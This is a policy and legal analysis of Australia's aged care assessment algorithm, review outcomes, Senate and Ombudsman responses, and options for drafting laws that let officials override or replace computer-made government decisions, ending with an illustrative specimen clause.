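To reassure assessors about accuracy, the department told them that the algorithm was built on data from more than 22,000 assessments. The assessments came from a three-month trial that started in April 2023. Taylor Fry, a firm of actuaries and data analysts, reviewed the trial data for the department, and its report is among the documents the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has released.

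Taylor Fry primarily considered whether the data was good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25, without determining funding directly. The firm thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before funding depended on it. It did not examine whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker, which was outside its scope.

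The firm also found that the depression scale and the two incontinence scales were each taken by under 3 per cent of the 22,002 people in the trial, or fewer than about 660. Taylor Fry reasonably thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for those tests, but the trial still provides much less evidence about people with these problems than its size suggests.

According to Liao, it also emerged at Senate estimates that the algorithm was never trialled before the rollout. This is consistent with the department's figure, because the 2023 trial collected answers to the IAT's questions but did not test what happened to people when the finished algorithm set their funding and no one could override it.

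### Complaints and reviews

A person who disagrees with a classification can ask the department to reconsider it within 28 days of receiving the decision notice. According to Liao, people made 989 requests for review between November 2025 and about early June 2026. There were 170 in all of 2024–25, under the earlier assessment arrangements, so the monthly rate rose roughly tenfold.

The number of review requests is still small compared with the number of assessments. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department counted more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If assessors kept that pace, they completed about 117,000 in the seven months, and fewer than one in 100 led to a request for review. This low rate doesn't show that the other results were right, since a frail person may not have the energy to challenge a government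 decision within 28 days.

By early June the department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Outcome not given | 65 | 11% |

The 132 changed decisions are 22 per cent of the finalised requests, and 59 per cent of the 224 cases in which the department clearly affirmed or changed the decision. Neither figure is an error rate for the IAT, because people who ask for a review are not a random sample. Withdrawals are the largest group and could have many causes. For example, the person may have given up, obtained a new assessment or died.

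A more fundamental problem with using these outcomes to judge the algorithm is that a reviewer ordinarily has to apply the same Rules as the original delegate. The reviewer can fix a wrong answer about someone's mobility, but cannot choose a higher level just because the correct answers produced a poor result. Some of the 92 people whose classifications the department affirmed may therefore have had the strongest clinical cases. The Administrative Review Tribunal would face much the same limit.

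HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports that families, assessors and advocates had made hundreds of complaints about the tool by mid-April 2026. Ageing Australia, which represents aged care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of people receiving incorrect outcomes. Its members are well placed to notice when a client needs more help, but they also earn more when a client's funding rises, and they collected the cases they found troubling. The examples therefore show that there is a problem, but neither they nor the number of complaints shows how common it is.

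### The Senate's bill and the government's pathway

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026. The Greens, the Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock had jointly sponsored it (Greens, *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026), and Labor opposed it.

According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, the bill would let a qualified assessor overturn the algorithm's outcome if they believed the IAT had "under-identified" a person's care needs or priority level. The assessor could therefore correct a result that was too low but not one that was too generous. Like the migration power, this one would allow only a more favourable decision, though the assessor would not need to show that the program had malfunctioned.

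Liao would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and would offer a reassessment to anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the algorithm got it wrong. The reassessment offer is generous but could be slow to deliver. According to the ANAO, about 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, for an average of 53.5 days.

Rae announced his own change on the day of the vote. He told ABC radio that some people's complex circumstances "don't necessarily fit neatly into a framework". SBS News reported that if an assessment organisation judges on clinical grounds that the tool does not cater for someone's needs, it will be able to escalate the case to the System Governor, who can then decide it. Rae expected this to happen in a "small number" of cases.

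The opposition objected that only legislation could guarantee human review (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The government expects the pathway for exceptional circumstances to start in January 2027, according to EconoTimes.

| | Existing power in the Act | Senate bill | Escalation pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | The System Governor | A qualified assessor | The assessment organisation |
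| Who decides | The System Governor | The assessor | The System Governor |
| Trigger | An automated decision isn't correct | The assessor believes that the IAT under-identified the person's needs or priority | In the organisation's clinical view, the tool does not cater for the person's needs |
| Direction of change | Up or down, as the department describes it | Up only | No limit announced |
| Status | In force | Passed by the Senate; not law by late November 2026 | Due to start in January 2027 |

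Both new schemes address the gap in the existing power, because neither requires showing that the algorithm broke its own rules. They differ mainly in how much authority they give the assessor. Under the Senate bill, the assessor who visited the man with motor neurone disease could raise his level directly. Under the pathway, the assessor's organisation would have to agree to escalate his case, and he would then have to wait for the System Governor to decide, a delay that could matter as much to him as the decision itself.

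The pathway's one advantage is that a single office sees every escalated case, so it can treat similar cases alike and notice when the algorithm keeps failing the same kind of person. Thousands of assessors acting separately cannot easily do either, and the government's concern about consistency would apply fully to them. The disadvantage is that the older person depends on the organisation to raise the case. If the organisation is busy, or wary of the department that pays it, the System Governor may never hear about the person.

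The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people deal with the aged care system, called the pathway "a sensible approach". But its chief executive, Craig Gear, said that independent advocates should be part of the process and that the government still had to clarify how people could appeal. He also wanted the pathway to take account of changes in a person's circumstances after the assessment.

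The Senate bill went on to the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. It had not become law by late November 2026, when a Senate committee was still asking for legislation to let assessors override the algorithm. In the petition, a campaigner accuses the government of blocking the bill in the House. That is plausible, given how Labor voted in the Senate, but the accusation alone does not establish whether the House rejected the bill or never voted on it.

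### The Ombudsman's findings

In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation, which the Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed as an inquiry into the use of the IAT (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). HelloCare was less impressed, because the Ombudsman was examining complaints about the system, not the algorithm itself.

The Ombudsman published the results on 26 October and, according to EconoTimes, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. The public also could not tell from the published information how an assessor's answers produced a classification.

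The Ombudsman found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One was that people affected by automated decisions should have a plain-language explanation and a way to seek review, and that agencies should publish their business rules and algorithms. The other was that a body should monitor and audit automated decisions.

The Ombudsman said that without more openness, the IAT was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a departmental official had written in the email about the regression equations that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could scrutinise it. Both descriptions can be right, because the equations may be simple enough for a statistician to check quickly, but only if the statistician has them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026,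 less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results.

HelloCare's complaint in April turned out to be partly justified. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman did not check whether the results were clinically right or calculate an error rate. The finding of unreasonable administration doesn't depend on an error rate, since a system that makes assessors accept results they believe are harmful is hard to defend even if this happens rarely. But an error rate would help decide between the two remedies. A single office could probably handle the exceptions if the algorithm fails one person in 1,000, but at 200,000 assessments a year, a failure rate of one in 20 would mean 10,000 exceptions.

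An auditor could test this by having a second experienced clinician assess a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's result. Checking classifications against the Rules would not measure it. Because clinicians also disagree with each other, the auditor would need to know how often two of them would give the same person different levels.

In reply, the department cited the 22,000 trials from 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it said had informed changes to the algorithm. The assessments are the better evidence because they come from ordinary use on a much larger scale. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

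The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing assessment delegates to substitute a decision if the outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Unlike the Senate bill, this would in principle also let a delegate reduce a classification that was clinically too high. It would give the power to the delegate, who formally makes the decision, rather than to the assessor, as the Senate bill does. The department only "noted" the recommendation, which commits it to nothing, and pointed to its narrower escalation process.

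The government has also announced an independent review of how the system sets classifications and priorities. It expects to publish the report and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027. The escalation pathway should be operating before then, while the number of people who need it is still unknown.

### The Senate committee's interim report

A Senate inquiry had meanwhile been examining the whole Support at Home program. In July, the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) argued that the IAT, the structure of co-payments, rising service prices and too much reliance on hardship processes were "all too often" speeding up people's decline and their entry to hospital or residential care. If so, underfunding someone's home care may not even save money, because the government pays for much of the more expensive care that follows.

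The committee's interim report came out in late November. It recommended reviewing how much older people pay towards their services and giving clinicians the power to override the assessment algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that the committee wanted the law changed immediately and blamed flawed scoring in the IAT for severe delays and higher costs.

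The Ombudsman's investigation does not by itself fully support the committee's view of the harm, because the Ombudsman did not measure how often the scoring was wrong. The effects of a low classification and high co-payments are also hard to separate, since both leave a person with less care. It is easier to justify an override than to show that the algorithm caused most of the delay. By the time the committee reported, the government had accepted that the tool does not suit everyone, and the remaining dispute was over whether the assessor or the System Governor should have the power to depart from its result.

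## Choices in drafting a substitution power

The central question in the aged care dispute was who may depart from a computer's result. Anyone drafting a substitution power has to settle that question and also decide what triggers the power, whether an official must use it or at least consider using it, whether the new decision may leave the person worse off, and what the agency must tell the person and the public.

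Two recent laws and a bill take different approaches to substitution powers. A 2024 Act about text messages has unusually full safeguards. A 2026 disability insurance law allows computers to make discretionary decisions but lets only one person replace them. A private member's bill would allow human override across the federal government, but it probably won't pass. Neither law gives an affected person a right to have someone consider a correction.

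### Three texts and where they stand

Scammers can send text messages that appear to come from a bank. To address this, the *Telecommunications Amendment (SMS Sender ID Register) Act 2024* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) created a register of sender IDs, the names that appear at the top of a message in place of a phone number. The Act has been in force since 5 March 2025, and the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) is responsible for the register. The Attorney-General's Department cites the Act as an example of "a more complete set of safeguards".

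Those safeguards are in section 484K, separate from the substitution power in section 484J(4). Section 484J lets ACMA's Chair arrange for programs to approve or refuse applicants, accept or refuse sender IDs, and send the notices. It treats what a program does as ACMA's own action, and lets ACMA substitute a new decision. Under section 484K, the Chair must take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that a program does only what ACMA could validly do. A breach of that duty does not invalidate the program's decisions. This protects businesses from having their registrations voided by a management failure, but it also leaves the duty without an obvious penalty.

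The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disability. It had 774,456 participants at the end of March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The government introduced that bill in May. Parliament passed it on 19 August, and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the NDIS (2026).

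*Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), written for the Human Technology Institute, a university research centre, analysed the bill as introduced. Section 59B(4) let the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme use programs for decisions that involve discretion or evaluative judgement. Section 59C(2) let the Minister add any other provision of the Act to the list that programs could handle. Section 59B(7) was a true substitution power, which the chief executive could use if satisfied that the computer's action was "not correct or preferable". Section 202(2A) prevented the chief executive from delegating this power.

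Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly authorised computers to make discretionary decisions, but older Acts come close. The Therapeutic Goods Act, for example, lets a program make any decision the Secretary can make under the Act, including those that need judgement. The NDIS law is new mainly because it expressly mentions discretion.

The House of Representatives made one change to the bill's automation provisions, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The chief executive must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. The department's summary of the Senate amendments, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists no other changes to these provisions.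 The substitution power therefore probably became law as introduced, but anyone relying on it should check the wording of the Act.

Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026 on 7 September. She based it on her March policy paper, *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney 2026), in which she proposed that for high-risk uses someone should have to check the computer's decision and have power to "override and modify" it. The required check suggests that this person would act before the decision takes effect, which is an override in the strict sense, but "modify" might also cover a decision already in force. The proposal does not settle whether the bill contains a substitution power, so an adviser should check whether any clause lets an official replace a decision the computer has already made.

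The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards, according to a news summary on Chaney's website, *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026).

| | SMS Act | NDIS law, as introduced | Chaney's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to replace a decision | Yes | Yes | An "override" for high-risk decisions |
| Who holds it | ACMA | The chief executive, personally | A human, not further identified |
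| Trigger | Decision not correct, or a program accepted a deceptive sender ID | Action not correct or preferable | None stated |
| Duty to consider using it | None stated | None | A human must check high-risk decisions |
| Notice and publicity | Notice within 14 days, a website statement and annual counts | Website details before certain arrangements start (added by amendment in July 2026) | Notice, explanation and a public register |
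| Status | In force | Law since August 2026 | Introduced in September 2026 |

### Who may start the process

A substitution power that only officials can start costs little to run and protects finality, because the agency controls its own workload and nobody can keep a file open by making repeated requests. A person who wants a different result may still be able to seek merits review. But the agency has to notice its own errors, and the affected person will often notice them first, for example from a payslip.

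The NDIS law gives the whole power to one person, the chief executive. This favours consistency but creates a queue, as does the aged care escalation pathway. If one participant in 100 asked for a correction each year, the chief executive would receive about 7,700 requests, or 31 every working day. Brennan and colleagues predict backlogs and warn that small errors could grow into serious ones while people wait.

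Staff could screen the requests, but the High Court's decision in *Davis* suggests that they may exceed their authority if, by choosing which cases a decision-maker sees, they in effect make a judgement that Parliament has reserved for that person. Objective screening rules would be safer, but they would work badly for the unusual cases that most need attention.

Brennan and colleagues would let ordinary officers replace a decision, provided the new one was no less accurate and respected human rights. Officers will sometimes disagree, so two people with the same needs could get different support. An agency can reduce that risk by training the officers and having a central team review every substitution. This seems better than having the chief executive make the substitutions, because people get their corrections and the central team can still spot patterns.

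The drafter also has to make sure that the official can decide independently of the program. Chaney describes assessment systems in which a reviewer can only reassess the person and run the new answers through the same program, which does not help if the program's rule fits the person badly.

### What condition triggers the power

A trigger limited to incorrect decisions favours finality and equal treatment. Everyone with the same facts should get the same answer, and an official cannot reopen a lawful decision when a persistent applicant asks for a better one. A wider trigger, which also covers decisions that are lawful but not preferable, lets officials correct poor judgement, but it may mostly benefit people who know how to ask.

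The SMS Act has a narrow trigger, which lets ACMA replace a decision that is "not correct". It adds a second ground for decisions to accept a sender ID that would mislead a reasonable person about who sent a message or what it was for. Suppose a scammer registers a name that resembles a bank's and meets every criterion in the rules. The program has to accept it, so the acceptance is arguably correct. The second ground lets ACMA replace that decision without having to show that it was "not correct". A drafter who can predict the most harmful kind of result can add a specific ground for it in the same way, without making every other decision easier to reopen.

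The NDIS law needs a wider trigger because its programs may make decisions that have several lawful answers. "Not correct or preferable" uses the standard that tribunals apply, so officials and lawyers already know roughly what it means. The wording is a little clumsy because someone could argue that it doesn't cover a decision that is correct but not preferable, though the sensible reading is that it does.

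Brennan and colleagues object to relying on later correction for these decisions at all. They argue that a human should exercise discretion the first time, because harm may occur before anyone seeks a review. They would allow an exception where automated discretion clearly benefits the person. Under the bill, the chief executive would write a standard operating procedure for automating evaluative decisions. Brennan and colleagues think that even a procedure confining programs to the objective parts of a decision would be a weak protection, because Parliament could not disallow it.

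Their objection is strong for decisions about someone's daily care but weaker for small discretionary decisions that arise thousands of times, such as whether to accept a form one day late. Having a person make those decisions might cost more than the matter is worth. If Parliament does allow a program to exercise discretion, a power to replace only "incorrect" decisions would not cover the mistakes the program is most likely to make.

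### Whether to make consideration or substitution compulsory

Both the SMS Act and the NDIS bill use permissive wording, which probably leaves the official a choice. ACMA's *Notice about use of computer programs for SMS Sender ID Register decisions* goes further and states that if an automated decision is incorrect, ACMA "will make a substitute decision". This is good practice, but the promise is only on a website, so ACMA could change it without going back to Parliament.

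Under the NDIS bill, a person seeking a substituted decision would approach the chief executive "as a supplicant", in the words of Brennan and colleagues, and could not compel an answer. By contrast, if someone asks for an unscheduled reassessment of their support plan and the agency does not decide within 90 days, the same law treats the request as refused and the person can seek review, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. Parliament could have attached a similar rule to requests for substitution so that people would not wait indefinitely, although 90 days is still a long time to wait for essential care.

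The argument against compulsion is mostly about cost. One of the constituents Chaney quotes supported appeals to "a real person" but worried about "clogging up the system". The cost depends heavily on what the law compels. If a program made 200,000 decisions a year and a person had to spend ten minutes checking each one, the checks would take about 33,000 hours, or the work of roughly 20 full-time staff. If staff instead reviewed decisions only on request, and 2 per cent of people asked for a correction, at half an hour per request the work would take 2,000 hours, a little more than one person's job. Reviewing only on request would miss errors that nobody reported, so the agency would still need audits.

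Limiting compulsory checks to high-risk decisions would also save money, as long as the definition of high risk excludes enough decisions. Chaney suggests that high-risk uses could include those with a significant effect on someone's rights, high complexity or minimal human oversight. Minimal oversight is a poor test by itself because nearly every fully automated decision would meet it, including the Medicare rebate that her paper gives as an everyday example.

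A duty to substitute a correct decision requires little more work than a duty to consider substituting one, since the official has already found the error. Its main drawback is that the official could not make allowance for people who had relied on the original decision. The case for a duty to substitute is strongest where the Act allows only one answer and that answer helps the person affected.

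### Whether the person may end up worse off

A power that works only in the person's favour protects people who have relied on a decision, and nobody has to fear that asking for a correction will cost them money. But it also lets people keep windfalls. If a faulty program overpaid 1,000 people by $269.23 a fortnight, the agency would pay out about $7 million a year that the Act did not allow, while other people with identical incomes received the correct, lower amount.

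Overpayments can exceed underpayments. Brennan and colleagues cite an audit of the age pension, covering July 2021 to June 2024, that estimated underpayments of $1.33 billion and overpayments of $3.67 billion in a system that calculates pension rates. These figures do not separate computer faults from other causes, such as pensioners reporting their income late. But if an agency's errors fell in those proportions and it could replace decisions only in the recipient's favour, it could correct only about a quarter of the errors by value.

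The choice also depends on which decisions the agency automates. The Attorney-General's Department raised the option of letting a program make only beneficial decisions and sending possible refusals to a human. ACMA's arrangement of 31 October 2025 does this, letting programs approve applications but not refuse them, although the Act permits both. Nearly every mistake its programs can make is therefore to approve an application that ACMA should have refused. A power to replace decisions only with more favourable ones would be almost useless to ACMA, as it was to the Department of Home Affairs, whose programs could only grant visas.

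A drafter can include safeguards for people who may be worse off under a new decision. The Senate added safeguards of this kind for NDIS debts, though not for substituted decisions. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, the agency must tell a participant that a debt exists and why, and allow 28 days for a response, or 14 days for a provider. It must then explain any decision to recover the money. The agency can also waive debts of up to $500, up from $200, where recovery would not be cost-effective. The same steps would work for a substitution power, letting the agency stop an overpayment without sending the person an unexpected bill.

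### What notice and public reporting to require

Section 484K of the SMS Act requires ACMA to give written notice of a substituted decision within 14 days of making it. The notice must include a statement about review rights, and the Act makes substituted decisions reviewable. Other provisions require the notice of the original decision to disclose that a computer made it, so a business learns this before it has any reason to complain.

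Section 484K does not give the business a chance to respond before the substitution, because the 14 days run after it. The common law probably does, since the Act excludes the hearing rule for removing an entry from the register but not for substituting a decision. The substituted decision takes effect from the date of the original unless ACMA chooses another day, so a business could learn that it lost its registration months earlier.

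Notices cost money, and people who receive too many may stop reading them. The Attorney-General's Department calls this "notification fatigue" and is particularly concerned about it for minor or routine decisions. Notification fatigue is a reason to keep routine notices short, but a weak reason to omit notice of a substitution, because the person already has a letter stating a different result.

Section 484K also requires ACMA's annual report to give the number and kinds of substituted decisions, and the kinds of computer-made decisions that were not correct. Few agencies publish anything comparable. ACMA's 2025–26 report should be the first to cover a period in which its programs were authorised to make these decisions.

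Even so, the figures could be misleading. ACMA does not have to report how many decisions its programs made, so readers may be unable to calculate the rate of substitution. ACMA can also correct a mistaken approval by revoking it or by removing a sender ID from the register, and section 484K does not require ACMA to count either as a substitution. Removal is the easier route because ACMA does not have to offer a hearing first.

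Publishing how a program works helps outsiders find faults that no individual could see. Chaney proposes a public register of systems, and would publish the weights they use and the results of tests before launch. She accepts possible exceptions for commercial secrets or where publication might let people game the system. Her survey of 761 people in her electorate found nearly 65 per cent support for publishing these details and nearly 85 per cent for telling people when a computer was involved. The respondents may not be typical of the country, but they seem to care more about their own case than about how the systems work.

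### The Royal Commission's recommendations and the government's framework

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the federal government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services (recommendation 17.1). Where an agency automates decisions, people should have a clear path to review, and the agency should explain the process in plain language on its website and make its business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. The Commission also recommended that the government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use (recommendation 17.2).

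Neither recommendation calls for a substitution power, although the Commission regarded human intervention as one of the most effective safeguards against failure, according to the Attorney-General's Department. A review path is of little use if nobody can change the result. But both recommendations ask the government only to "consider" new laws or a new body, and the government promised to do so. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that Chaney told Parliament the government had accepted the recommendations and failed to implement them. The criticism of the delay is fair, but it makes the original promise sound firmer than it was.

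The department's public consultation closed in January 2025. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of leading work on a framework for federal agencies, as one of five priorities for AI safety, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In September a spokesperson said consultations were continuing, to make the framework "appropriate, effective, and durable". The Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells agencies to consult the department before asking for a clause that authorises automated decisions, which may make new clauses more alike but doesn't change existing ones.

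From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must describe the kinds of decisions that computer programs make and the personal information they use, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). iTnews reports that when the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions, only four disclosed that they did so. Disclosure alone does not give anyone the power to correct a computer-made decision.

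### A right to human intervention

Another approach is to give the affected person a right to human intervention on request, as UK data protection law does. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's general restriction on fully automated decisions but kept safeguards for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Unlike under most Australian substitution powers, the person can start the process and the organisation has to respond. The organisation would also find it hard to avoid these safeguards by having an official approve results without power to change them. But the person has to know about the right and use it, so it is a poor way to correct thousands of unnoticed errors. Human intervention does not guarantee a different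 result either. In Australia, Parliament would still need to make sure that the official had legal power to replace the decision, because otherwise the official might hear the person's case but be unable to help.

### A specimen clause

The following clause is the author's own illustration, written for an Act that pays benefits. It does not come from any Act or bill.

> (1) The Secretary may replace a decision made by a computer program, at the request of an affected person or on the Secretary's own initiative.
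>
> (2) The Secretary must consider replacing the decision if a request or other information gives reasonable grounds to think it is wrong.
>
> (3) A decision is wrong if, on the facts at the time, this Act did not allow it, or this Act allowed a choice and another decision was preferable.
>
> (4) If this Act allowed only one decision, and that decision is more favourable to the person, the Secretary must make it with effect from the date of the original.
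>
> (5) The Secretary may make a less favourable decision only within 12 months of the original, and only after giving the person reasons and 28 days to respond. It takes effect no earlier than the day the person receives notice of it, unless the person knowingly gave false information.
>
> (6) If a person makes a request within 12 months of the original decision and the Secretary does not decide it within 28 days, the Secretary is taken to have refused it. The person may apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal for review of any replacement, or of the refusal of a request made within those 12 months.
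>
> (7) The Secretary must give the person written notice of a replacement within 14 days, with reasons, the date of effect and the person's review rights.
>
> (8) Each year the Secretary must publish the number of computer-made decisions, requests and replacements, the number of replacements that were more and less favourable, and the kinds of error found.
>
> (9) The Secretary may delegate these powers to a trained officer. The program's result does not bind the person who makes the new decision.

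Subsection (1) lets the affected person start the process, but the agency can also act without them, for example to correct errors it finds in an audit. Subsection (2) requires the Secretary to consider credible evidence from any source, but not a complaint without evidence.

Subsection (3) defines "wrong" because existing Acts do not define "incorrect". The definition covers poor discretionary decisions as well as errors of fact and law, which makes decisions somewhat less final. If the program only applied a fixed formula, a drafter could leave out the words about discretionary decisions. The phrase "on the facts at the time" prevents someone from using a later change in income to reopen an old decision.

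Under subsection (4), the man on $200 a fortnight would receive $469.23 and his arrears. The duty applies only to cases with one lawful answer, so it does not force the Secretary to accept every argument about a discretion.

Subsection (5) lets the agency stop an overpayment but, by design, usually lets the recipient keep past overpayments. If 1,000 people had each received $1,346.15 too much, the agency would give up about $1.35 million, plus whatever it paid while they responded. In return, people could rely on what the government told them, and the agency would have a reason to find its errors early. This subsection would not suit medicines or biosecurity, where an official may need to withdraw an approval the same day.

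The deadline in subsection (6) helps people whose phone calls go unanswered. A person who makes a request and hears nothing can go to the tribunal after 28 days, even if the time to appeal against the original decision has run out. The deadline applies only where someone has made a request, so the law does not treat the agency as having refused to correct every computer-made decision that nobody questioned. The 12-month limit gives the agency some finality, although the Secretary could still correct an older underpayment.

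Subsection (7) takes its 14-day period from section 484K. Unlike that section, subsection (8) includes the total number of decisions. It also separates corrections that helped people from those that did not. The agency would have to record some extra information, but most of it should already be in the file.

Subsection (9) prevents a backlog of cases waiting for the chief executive. Its second sentence means the officer can't just run the same program again and call the result a new decision.
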